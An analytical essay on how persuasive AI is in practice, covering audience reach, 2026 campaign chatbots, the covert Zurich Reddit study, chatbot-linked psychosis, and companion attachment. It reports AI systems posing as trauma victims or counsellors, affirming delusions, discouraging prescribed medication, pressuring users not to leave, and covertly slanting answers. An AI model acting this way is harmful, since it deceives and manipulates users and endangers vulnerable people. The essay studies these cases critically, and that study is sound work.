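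An argument can also go unheard because its subject never comes up. An assistant may have an excellent case for a land tax, but a user who only asks about recipes and train times won't hear it unless the assistant changes the subject, which would look odd.

### Reach and persuasiveness

The total effect of a message on the public is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect per person. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have concentrated on persuasiveness, although audience size varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

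Suppose one post moves each of its 2,000 readers by 3 points, and another moves each of its 200,000 readers by 1 point. To match the second post's total effect, the first would have to move each reader by 100 points, the whole length of the scale.

If this is right, a more intelligent persuader trying to sway the public would gain more by getting noticed than by arguing better. Intelligence might well help it get noticed too, since some people write much better headlines than others. But the public's time is limited, and one persuader's gain in attention is usually another's loss. If people spend ten minutes a day on politics and AI multiplies the number of political messages by ten, the average message gets a tenth of the time. The argument doesn't apply to a persuader that only needs to convince one chief executive who already reads its messages.

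Reach also affects how researchers should interpret small effects. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow proposed a measure that allows for it:

persuasion rate = (rise in the share who act) / (rise in the share exposed × share who would not have acted anyway).

If an appeal reaches 20% of a town and raises the share who donate from 10% to 11%, its persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.2 × 0.9), or about 5.6% of the people it reached who would not have donated anyway. *Blameocracy* (2025) applies this measure to political rhetoric that assigns blame. The rhetoric's persuasion rate for donations is 0.94% if it reached everyone it could have, but about 9.45% if it reached only a tenth of them. The donations are the same in both cases, so a tiny average effect may mean that a message was weak or that few people encountered it.

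### A chatbot that waits for its subject

Suppose a company's chatbot secretly favours an economic policy and argues for it whenever the subject comes up. After eight weeks, average support for the policy is 1 point higher among its users than among people who use an ordinary chatbot. A single openly persuasive conversation would have raised support by 10 points.

The covert effect is only a tenth as large. The policy may have seldom come up, so that most people heard no argument, or it may have come up often and the covert arguments were weak. The average effect fits both explanations, because the implied effect on each person who heard an argument depends on how many people heard one.

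| Share of people with whom the policy came up | Average effect on each of them (points) | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 40% |
| 50% | 2 | 20% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

If the policy came up with only one person in ten, the chatbot was as persuasive covertly as it would have been openly, and a version that found natural ways to raise the policy could have a far larger effect. If it came up with everyone, the covert arguments were weak, and raising the policy more often might not help much.

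One way to separate the two explanations is to compare people who raised the policy with the covert persuader and people who raised it with an ordinary chatbot. Comparing people who raised it with people who never did would be misleading, because those who ask a chatbot about economic policy probably differ from the rest in other ways. Timing also matters, because if someone discussed the policy in the first week, the effect could fade over the next seven.

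If the covert arguments were weak, secrecy was probably not the cause. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew its aim, even on the half of the issues where they were harder to persuade.

Brevity is a more plausible cause. In one version of the experiment in *Just the Facts*, the AI was told to be as brief as possible while still persuading. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims. Belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by nearly 14 points, not detectably less than in the longer version. But the whole conversation was about one subject. A covert persuader might fit only a sentence or two into an answer about mortgages, and the user would be thinking about the mortgage.

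### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

If every campaign could buy superhuman persuasion, its effects should have been visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Tadepalli looked for them and concluded that there was no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. He cites campaign spending of at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost badly. But viewers can't argue with an advertisement, so these ads lacked the back-and-forth that made AI so effective in experiments.

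Chatbots that canvass by text message are a closer test. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and his campaign counted only about 400 recipients, or 1.7%, who had a back-and-forth conversation with its chatbot, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli cites this figure and adds that 10% to 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more. The second figure is from the same article but isn't about Parsi's campaign. It came from Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains such chatbots for campaigns and so has an interest in making them sound engaging.

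Parsi's response rate was not unusually low. Vector told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 conversations per hundred texts. Some voters may have received several texts, so the share of people who replied could be higher.

A rough calculation shows how much a low response rate can cost a persuader. Suppose 1.7% of the people contacted have a conversation, and it moves them by 10 points, roughly the average that Simon gives for the British experiments of 2025. The average across everyone contacted then moves by

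0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points.

The two numbers come from different settings. One is the response to a long-shot candidate's texts in West Virginia, and the other is the effect of conversations about political issues with paid participants in Britain. People who reply to a campaign may also be easier or harder to persuade than people who don't.

Even 10 points is probably too high an estimate for a choice between candidates. CBS News describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Policy conversations lasting about six minutes moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a scale of 0 to 100, and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. If the effect were 4 points and the response rate were the same, the average shift across everyone contacted would be less than 0.07 points.

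Even a 1.7% response rate can be useful to a campaign. One supplier's system scores each voter from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the candidate, so the campaign knows whom to approach again. Parsi used his chatbot's ratings to find voters who strongly disagreed with him, then phoned them himself. Texts cost little to send, and a persuader who needs only a few receptive people can do without replies from the rest.

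Getting the first reply may be the hardest step, since people who do reply may then give a chatbot a lot of attention. Santalucia described a woman who knew from the start that she was talking to a digital assistant. After 30 to 45 minutes, she told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone. In the 2025 British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could leave after two turns and keep their basic payment, but the average conversation lasted seven turns.

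### What an election result can show

Tadepalli considers the overall result the most compelling evidence. If AI messages had changed many minds, he argues, voters should have swung late towards the side that sent most of them, and the polls would have partly missed the swing. Republicans paid for most of the AI advertisements, so they should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

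This inference is weak, because we don't know how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. A president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and the economy, the candidates and turnout also affect the result. Polls can also be wrong because one side's supporters are less willing to answer them. Suppose the advertisements reached half the electorate and won over one extra voter in every hundred who saw them. The Republican share would rise by 0.5 points, and nobody could detect that against a four-point polling error in the other direction.

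Democrats used AI too, since Parsi and Vector Political were both on their side. Crediting their chatbots for the four-point surprise would be an equally bad inference, because so few people replied to the texts. At most, the result is evidence that AI didn't cause an enormous swing towards Republicans. To detect a smaller effect, a campaign would have to randomly choose which voters its chatbot contacted and compare them with the others, as researchers have done with canvassing and phone calls.

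### Influence operations

Foreign governments have fewer scruples than most campaigns, and some have been using language models for years. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report, from 2024, on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations in the report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. He adds that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

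These operations failed to find an audience, so they show little about how their messages would have affected people who saw them. They also used models from 2024. OpenAI could report only the operations it caught, so those that blended in better were less likely to be included.

Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that a remark from an anonymous account has ever changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but such accounts can also work by making an opinion look common, even if people don't remember any single one of them.

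He explains the gap between experiments and the world by saying that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. A human canvasser, by contrast, has to get a person's attention before the door closes. The low response to campaign texts fits the point about attention well. The other two points are harder to check with election results, because when nobody reads a message, we can't tell how trusting or stubborn its readers would have been.

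### Between the median human and the median professional

Today's AI seems much less persuasive when judged more by its effects in the world than by its results in contests. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, sorts persuasive ability into four levels: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and superhuman persuasion. Linch's best guess is that AI is now between the median human and the median professional.

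Linch accepts that AI persuades better than expert humans in short text conversations, and thinks experiments may understate what current models could do. But Linch sees AI having much less reach and impact in the world than a professional level of skill would suggest. Linch trusts this general impression more than the limited experimental evidence, though with moderate uncertainty.

The assessment defines persuasion very broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships, creating new ideologies and changing what people think everyone else knows, as well as winning arguments. By this definition, a chatbot that argues brilliantly but can't get anyone to reply is a mediocre persuader. The contests measure only how well AI persuades people who are already paying attention. Linch could therefore be right about AI's overall level even though AI beats champion debaters in conversation.

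Low real-world impact could have other causes, though. Campaigns may not yet know how to use chatbots, and AI companies may train theirs to stay neutral. The Forethought assessment is a reasonable guide to how much AI persuades people now, but it would be a poor basis for predicting what AI could do if someone with money and a large audience tried hard to use it.

### Covert accounts on Reddit

The best-known evidence that AI can out-persuade people outside a paid experiment comes from a study that deceived its participants. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. Users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider or modify their view.

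*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary of their results, describes how the system wrote 16 possible replies to each post and used a language model to choose the best in a knockout tournament. Some replies drew only on the post. Others also used the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their earlier posts. A third group came from a model the researchers had trained on past replies that earned deltas.

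| Replies | Share that earned a delta | Rank among all regular users | Rank among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with personal information | 18% | 99th percentile | 98th percentile |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 98th percentile | 96th percentile |
| AI trained on successful replies | 9% | 88th percentile | 75th percentile |
| Human replies | 3% | n/a | n/a |

The experts were regular users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. Personal information made no clear difference, as in the British experiments.

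The reported rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the AI commented on, because people later deleted the rest. If the three versions were about equally common among those 478, the AI earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI would have succeeded on 6.6% of all the posts, still more than twice the human rate. This test is harsh on the AI, because the human rate might also fall if we counted deleted posts in the same way.

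The AI's lead over humans may also be partly due to lying. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI's comments that Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity or a personal experience to give itself authority. Linch lists some of the worst examples, including comments in which the AI posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. A human who invented a suitable life story for each discussion might also have earned more deltas. The released comments don't show which version of the AI wrote each one, which makes it harder to tell how much the lies helped.

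According to the Zurich summary, the university's ethics committee had approved the study and a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content, but Jaidka and Ahmed write that at least some of the AI agents were instructed to disregard ethical implications. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the public on 26 April 2025. Reddit's chief lawyer called the researchers' conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the preprint was withdrawn. The success rates come from interim results that were never peer reviewed.

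Linch argues that the deception makes the study more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie. This is a fair point about what a dishonest persuader could do, but it doesn't help us judge how much of the AI's success came from better arguments.

The study also provides little evidence about whether AI can get people to listen, because people who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked for disagreement. The AI's replies did have to compete with other replies to the same post, and they earned its accounts over 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. The experiment therefore strengthens the case that AI is persuasive in conversation with unpaid people, but it doesn't show that AI can reach people who haven't asked for disagreement, such as voters who ignore campaign texts.

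### Assistants that already have people's attention

A persuader inside an assistant that people use every day doesn't have to seek them out. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 42% of American adults said they used chatbots to look for information. In October, 8% said they had used them for information about the midterms, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a Princeton research centre, cites another survey that put election use at 40% and attributes the difference to how the question is asked.

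Some people ask chatbots for voting advice as well as facts. Asharq Al-Awsat reports on a Yale study of about 2,500 adults in 35 states who used chatbots at least once a week. Shortly before the midterms, 36% of them asked a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. When users didn't describe their own views, only Grok regularly recommended anyone, in 14% of conversations. When users did describe their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. People who use chatbots every week are not typical voters, but these users raised the topic themselves and were already paying attention, and many of them got a recommendation.

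A recommendation that matches a voter's stated views may just be useful. To look for slant, CITP had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly more towards the user's party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources hardly differed. These results are preliminary.

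A slant of this kind would confirm Democrats and Republicans in what they already think, so much of its effect on the overall vote would cancel out. A company that slanted every answer towards one party would push all of them in the same direction. Suppose this moved each person who asked about the election by 3 points. The average across all adults would move by 0.24 points if 8% of them asked and by 1.2 points if 40% did. The campaign texts might move it by only 0.07 points, even with a slightly larger effect on each person they reached.

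Having someone's attention is not enough to persuade them if the relevant subject rarely comes up. An election partly solves this problem because millions of people ask about the same choice within a few weeks and vote before the effect of an answer has had much time to fade.

Elections are also when researchers and journalists are most likely to check the answers. With only 160 users, CITP detected a difference of about 0.1 points on its seven-point scale of partisan slant. To move voters by several points, a company would probably need a much larger slant, which it would have to hide from anyone who asked the same questions from two accounts.

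## Long relationships and unusually susceptible people

Nearly all the experiments with AI persuaders measured the average effect of one conversation, but someone who asks an assistant about an election may still be talking to it every evening a year later. The average effect of one conversation could miss influence that builds up over months. It could also hide very large effects on a few people if the AI barely affects everyone else.

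Suppose a chatbot gained complete control over one user in 1,000, moving that person's opinion by 100 points, and had no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 0.1 points, too small for any of these experiments to detect. A study in which 1,000 people talked to the chatbot would have a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including no such person. But if the chatbot had 800 million users, it would control 800,000 people.

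Evidence about people whom chatbots affect this strongly comes mainly from psychiatry.

### Delusions that grew in conversation

A delusion is a false belief that someone firmly holds despite clear evidence against it. It is a common sign of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis. She was short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant when she asked GPT-4o to help her find a digital version of her brother, who had died three years earlier. Over another sleepless night, she pressed it to "unlock" him. The chatbot told her it could never replace her brother, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced she could talk to him.

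She recovered within a week on medication. The delusions came back three months later, after she had stopped the medication, resumed the stimulant and lost sleep again while travelling. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" and which had done little to encourage the delusions. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the chat logs that GPT-4o helped form the original delusions, but they accept that the relapse suggests a smaller role for chatbots.

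A British man in his thirties talked at length to GPT-4o after taking psychedelic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports that he slept about five hours in six nights and came to believe that his brain had been perfected. The chatbot told him it was "finally unboxed". It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and partly on that advice, he refused it until he was on a psychiatric ward. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he took at the start are the more likely cause of his illness.

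Sometimes the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already receiving treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. In other cases the order is hard to establish. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, but she also had a fever and had gone a week without proper sleep when her parents took her to hospital.

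### How common the cases are

Case reports can't show how many people use chatbots heavily and stay well. Three larger searches at least provide a total to compare cases against. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of psychiatric patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A Danish team did the same in its own region, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. OpenAI looked for warning signs in ChatGPT conversations and published its estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

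| Source | Group searched | What the search counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | 215,712 patients | 28 whose psychosis seemed to worsen with chatbot use | 0.013% |
| Aarhus University | Nearly 54,000 patients | 38 with apparent harm of any kind | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in a given week | Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |

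The two 0.07% figures match by coincidence, because one describes psychiatric patients and the other describes all users in a single week. Only 11 of the 38 Danish patients had worsened delusions, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Both hospital searches could find only what staff had written down, and the Danish researchers expect they missed many cases.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts OpenAI's percentages into about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of emotional dependence. OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to flag some people wrongly to catch a useful share of those at risk. If one user in 10,000 really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system flagged 90% of them along with 0.06% of everyone else, it would flag 90 people correctly and 600 wrongly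 among a million users, or 0.07% in all. Unless OpenAI corrected for such errors, most of the 560,000 people could have been flagged wrongly.

Many of the remaining users would have been ill anyway. A 2018 review by Berta Moreno-Küstner and colleagues found that about 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder at any given time. At that rate, 3.2 million of 800 million users would have one even if no chatbot had ever harmed anyone, nearly six times OpenAI's estimate.

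To show that chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would need to find more new cases among users than among similar people who don't use them. Even then, the illness might be leading people to use chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that people at high risk of psychosis are more likely to use digital media in problematic ways.

The Vanderbilt records suggest that chatbots more often worsen psychosis than start it. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had set off symptoms in only three previously healthy patients. Seventeen patients were having their first psychotic episode, but 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before. People may be especially susceptible early in an illness, before anyone around them has recognised it.

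### Attachment without delusions

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users objected that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Some wrote that they had lost a friend. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protests show that some people were strongly attached to the model, but others may have missed a tool they knew well.

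People who become attached to chatbots may differ from those who develop delusions. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* had the impression that people who say they love a chatbot are mostly older and about four fifths female. At Vanderbilt, 19 of the 28 patients were male and the median age was 27.5. The commenter's impression is weak evidence, but the contrast suggests there may be no single group of susceptible people.

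Companies can use attachment for their own ends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps. Five of them responded to users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a description of physically holding the user back, and these tactics increased engagement.

OpenAI has trained GPT-5 to encourage human contact among users who prefer the model to people. On OpenAI's own test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable responses from 50% to 97%. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had earlier listed safeguards in long conversations as an area for improvement. In October, the company estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide.

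### What happens over weeks of contact

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Average use stayed close to five minutes a day throughout, though a chatbot with growing influence over people might have drawn them into longer conversations. People randomly assigned to a chatbot with an expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those using text.

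People who talked longer ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after allowing for their starting scores. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations. Dependence was also low after the first week, at about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 183 participants for 21 days. Some chatted daily with Replika, the most popular companion chatbot in the United States, while others played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot. Volunteers on a schedule may differ from people who seek out a companion, but the result counts against the idea that daily contact is enough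 to hook most people.

Repeated contact with an AI may still change how people feel about dealing with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI (one that flatters and agrees), a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Over time, the sycophantic AI made dealing with people feel harder and less rewarding.

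In another trial, participants had 20 daily sessions with an AI that sought a relationship with some of them and avoided one with others, to varying degrees. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that the effects depended on both how strongly the AI behaved this way and how long people were exposed to it. A single session may therefore be a poor guide to how attached people will become.

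There is much less evidence about whether opinions keep changing. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults discussed the same topic with an AI once a week for four weeks. The paper presents the data without analysing whether changes in opinion accumulated. The data would also be a poor test of directed persuasion, because the AI was instructed to point out fallacies, but not to argue for a particular side, and participants rated how much their opinion had changed, but not in which direction. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data, and people the AI annoyed may have been more likely to drop out.

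Opinion change seems to level off within one conversation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that people shifted their stance less and less often as they talked with an AI, and from the 21st turn they mostly kept the same stance. A new conversation the next day might move them again, or they might already have heard the best arguments. Earlier changes fade between conversations, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when they questioned people again months later.

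### Harming a mind and steering it

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* considers AI-associated delusions clear evidence that existing systems can "hack" people. Some users have wrecked their lives and gained nothing except the delusion that they are historically important or intellectually special. The piece argues that if systems that aren't trying to control anyone can do this, a superintelligence that tried could easily recruit vast numbers of people.

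Another writer answers that causing psychosis is a different kind of thing from persuading someone. The writer thinks such cases are fairly rare and that forums about AI attract an unusual number of the people affected. The writer adds that books, radio and even colonoscopies have also triggered psychosis, and a colonoscopy doesn't involve persuasion. This comparison is less convincing for chatbots because they reply. Pierre and colleagues note that people with psychosis often believe television or radio is referring to them, whereas their patient's chatbot helped to shape her delusions.

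The disagreement becomes clearer if we separate how far a person moves, who decides the direction and who picks the person.

| Case | Size of effect | Who chose the direction | Who chose the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions during chatbot use | Enormous for a few people | Largely the person, whose ideas the chatbot encouraged | Nobody |
| Emotional pressure at goodbyes | More engagement with the app | Presumably the app's makers | Nobody, since it affects anyone who tries to leave |
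| Contests with expert humans | About 13 points on average | The researchers | Nobody, since a computer assigned people at random |
| Mind control | As large as the controller needs | The controller | The controller |

The delusions show that a large effect is possible in a few people, but the patients mostly set its direction. The woman was already looking for her brother when she asked GPT-4o for help.

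*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how a chatbot can make people more certain without telling them anything new. Suppose you are guessing the rule behind some number sequences and are evenly split between "rising even numbers" and "any rising numbers". If the second rule is right, a random sequence of three has roughly a one in eight chance of being all even, so a random example such as 4, 6, 8 should raise your belief in the first rule from 50% to 89%. But if a chatbot chose that example because you had just suggested even numbers, your belief should stay at 50%.

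In an experiment with number rules like these, 105 people used an ordinary chatbot, and their confidence in their own guesses rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds. The researchers could not distinguish the chatbot's behaviour from that of one instructed to confirm people's guesses. The chatbot strengthened whatever each person already thought rather than leading everyone to the same answer.

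The British man's refusal of his medication is the closest these case reports come to steering. The chatbot gave specific advice and he followed it, at some risk to himself. But he already believed he was having a spiritual awakening, so the advice fit that belief.

A system that deliberately tried to steer people might do better. It could encourage whichever of a person's ideas suited its plans and ignore the rest, or look for users whose ideas were already useful. Someone who feels called to a great mission might welcome help deciding what it is. But a person in acute psychosis would be an unreliable agent. The woman was in hospital within hours of her long night with the chatbot, and the man about a week after his symptoms began.

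The writer who made the colonoscopy comparison ran an experiment in which people could repeatedly try to persuade a target, with both the target and the goal fixed in advance. The writer opened a market on a prediction site, where users bet play money on future events, and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". Users who had bet on "yes" had a month to talk the writer out of this, and the writer would have given them only about a 20% chance. One user sent messages every day, alternately aggressive and friendly, and eventually met the writer in person. On the last day several users pledged large donations to charity, and the writer settled the market as "yes".

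About $4,000 in donations helped bring this about, so bribery explains much of the result. Little was at stake, and the writer had chosen to keep listening. One reader objected that the writer had too much control over the result for it to reveal much about other people. Still, the month of pressure was aimed at one decision, unlike the conversations in the clinical reports.

### How compounding would show up

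To find out whether influence compounds, researchers would have to keep trying to persuade the same people towards a goal fixed in advance, and measure them every month. Suppose an assistant moves people by 5 points in the first month. The table shows the total shift if half of it fades each month, if none of it fades, and if none of it fades and growing trust makes each month's push a fifth stronger than the last.

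| After | Half fades each month | Nothing fades | Nothing fades and each push is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| 2 months | 7.5 points | 10 points | 11 points |
| 3 months | 8.8 points | 15 points | 18 points |
| 6 months | 9.8 points | 30 points | 50 points |

A study that stopped after one month couldn't distinguish between these. Nor would a rise between the first and second months be enough, because the total rises even when half of it fades. The clearest sign of compounding would be monthly gains that kept growing, at least until people approached the end of the scale.

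The researchers would also need to include a comparison group using an ordinary assistant for the same length of time and follow up with everyone who quit, because dropouts can distort the average. Suppose an assistant moves five people by 10 points and another five not at all, for an average of 5 points. If three of the unmoved people leave, the average among the remaining seven is 7.1 points, even though no one's views have changed since the first average.

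Even steadily growing effects wouldn't amount to mind control if they appeared only in people who already leaned toward the assistant's view. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning each person a target belief from several that the person rejected, then counting how many people came to hold their assigned belief.
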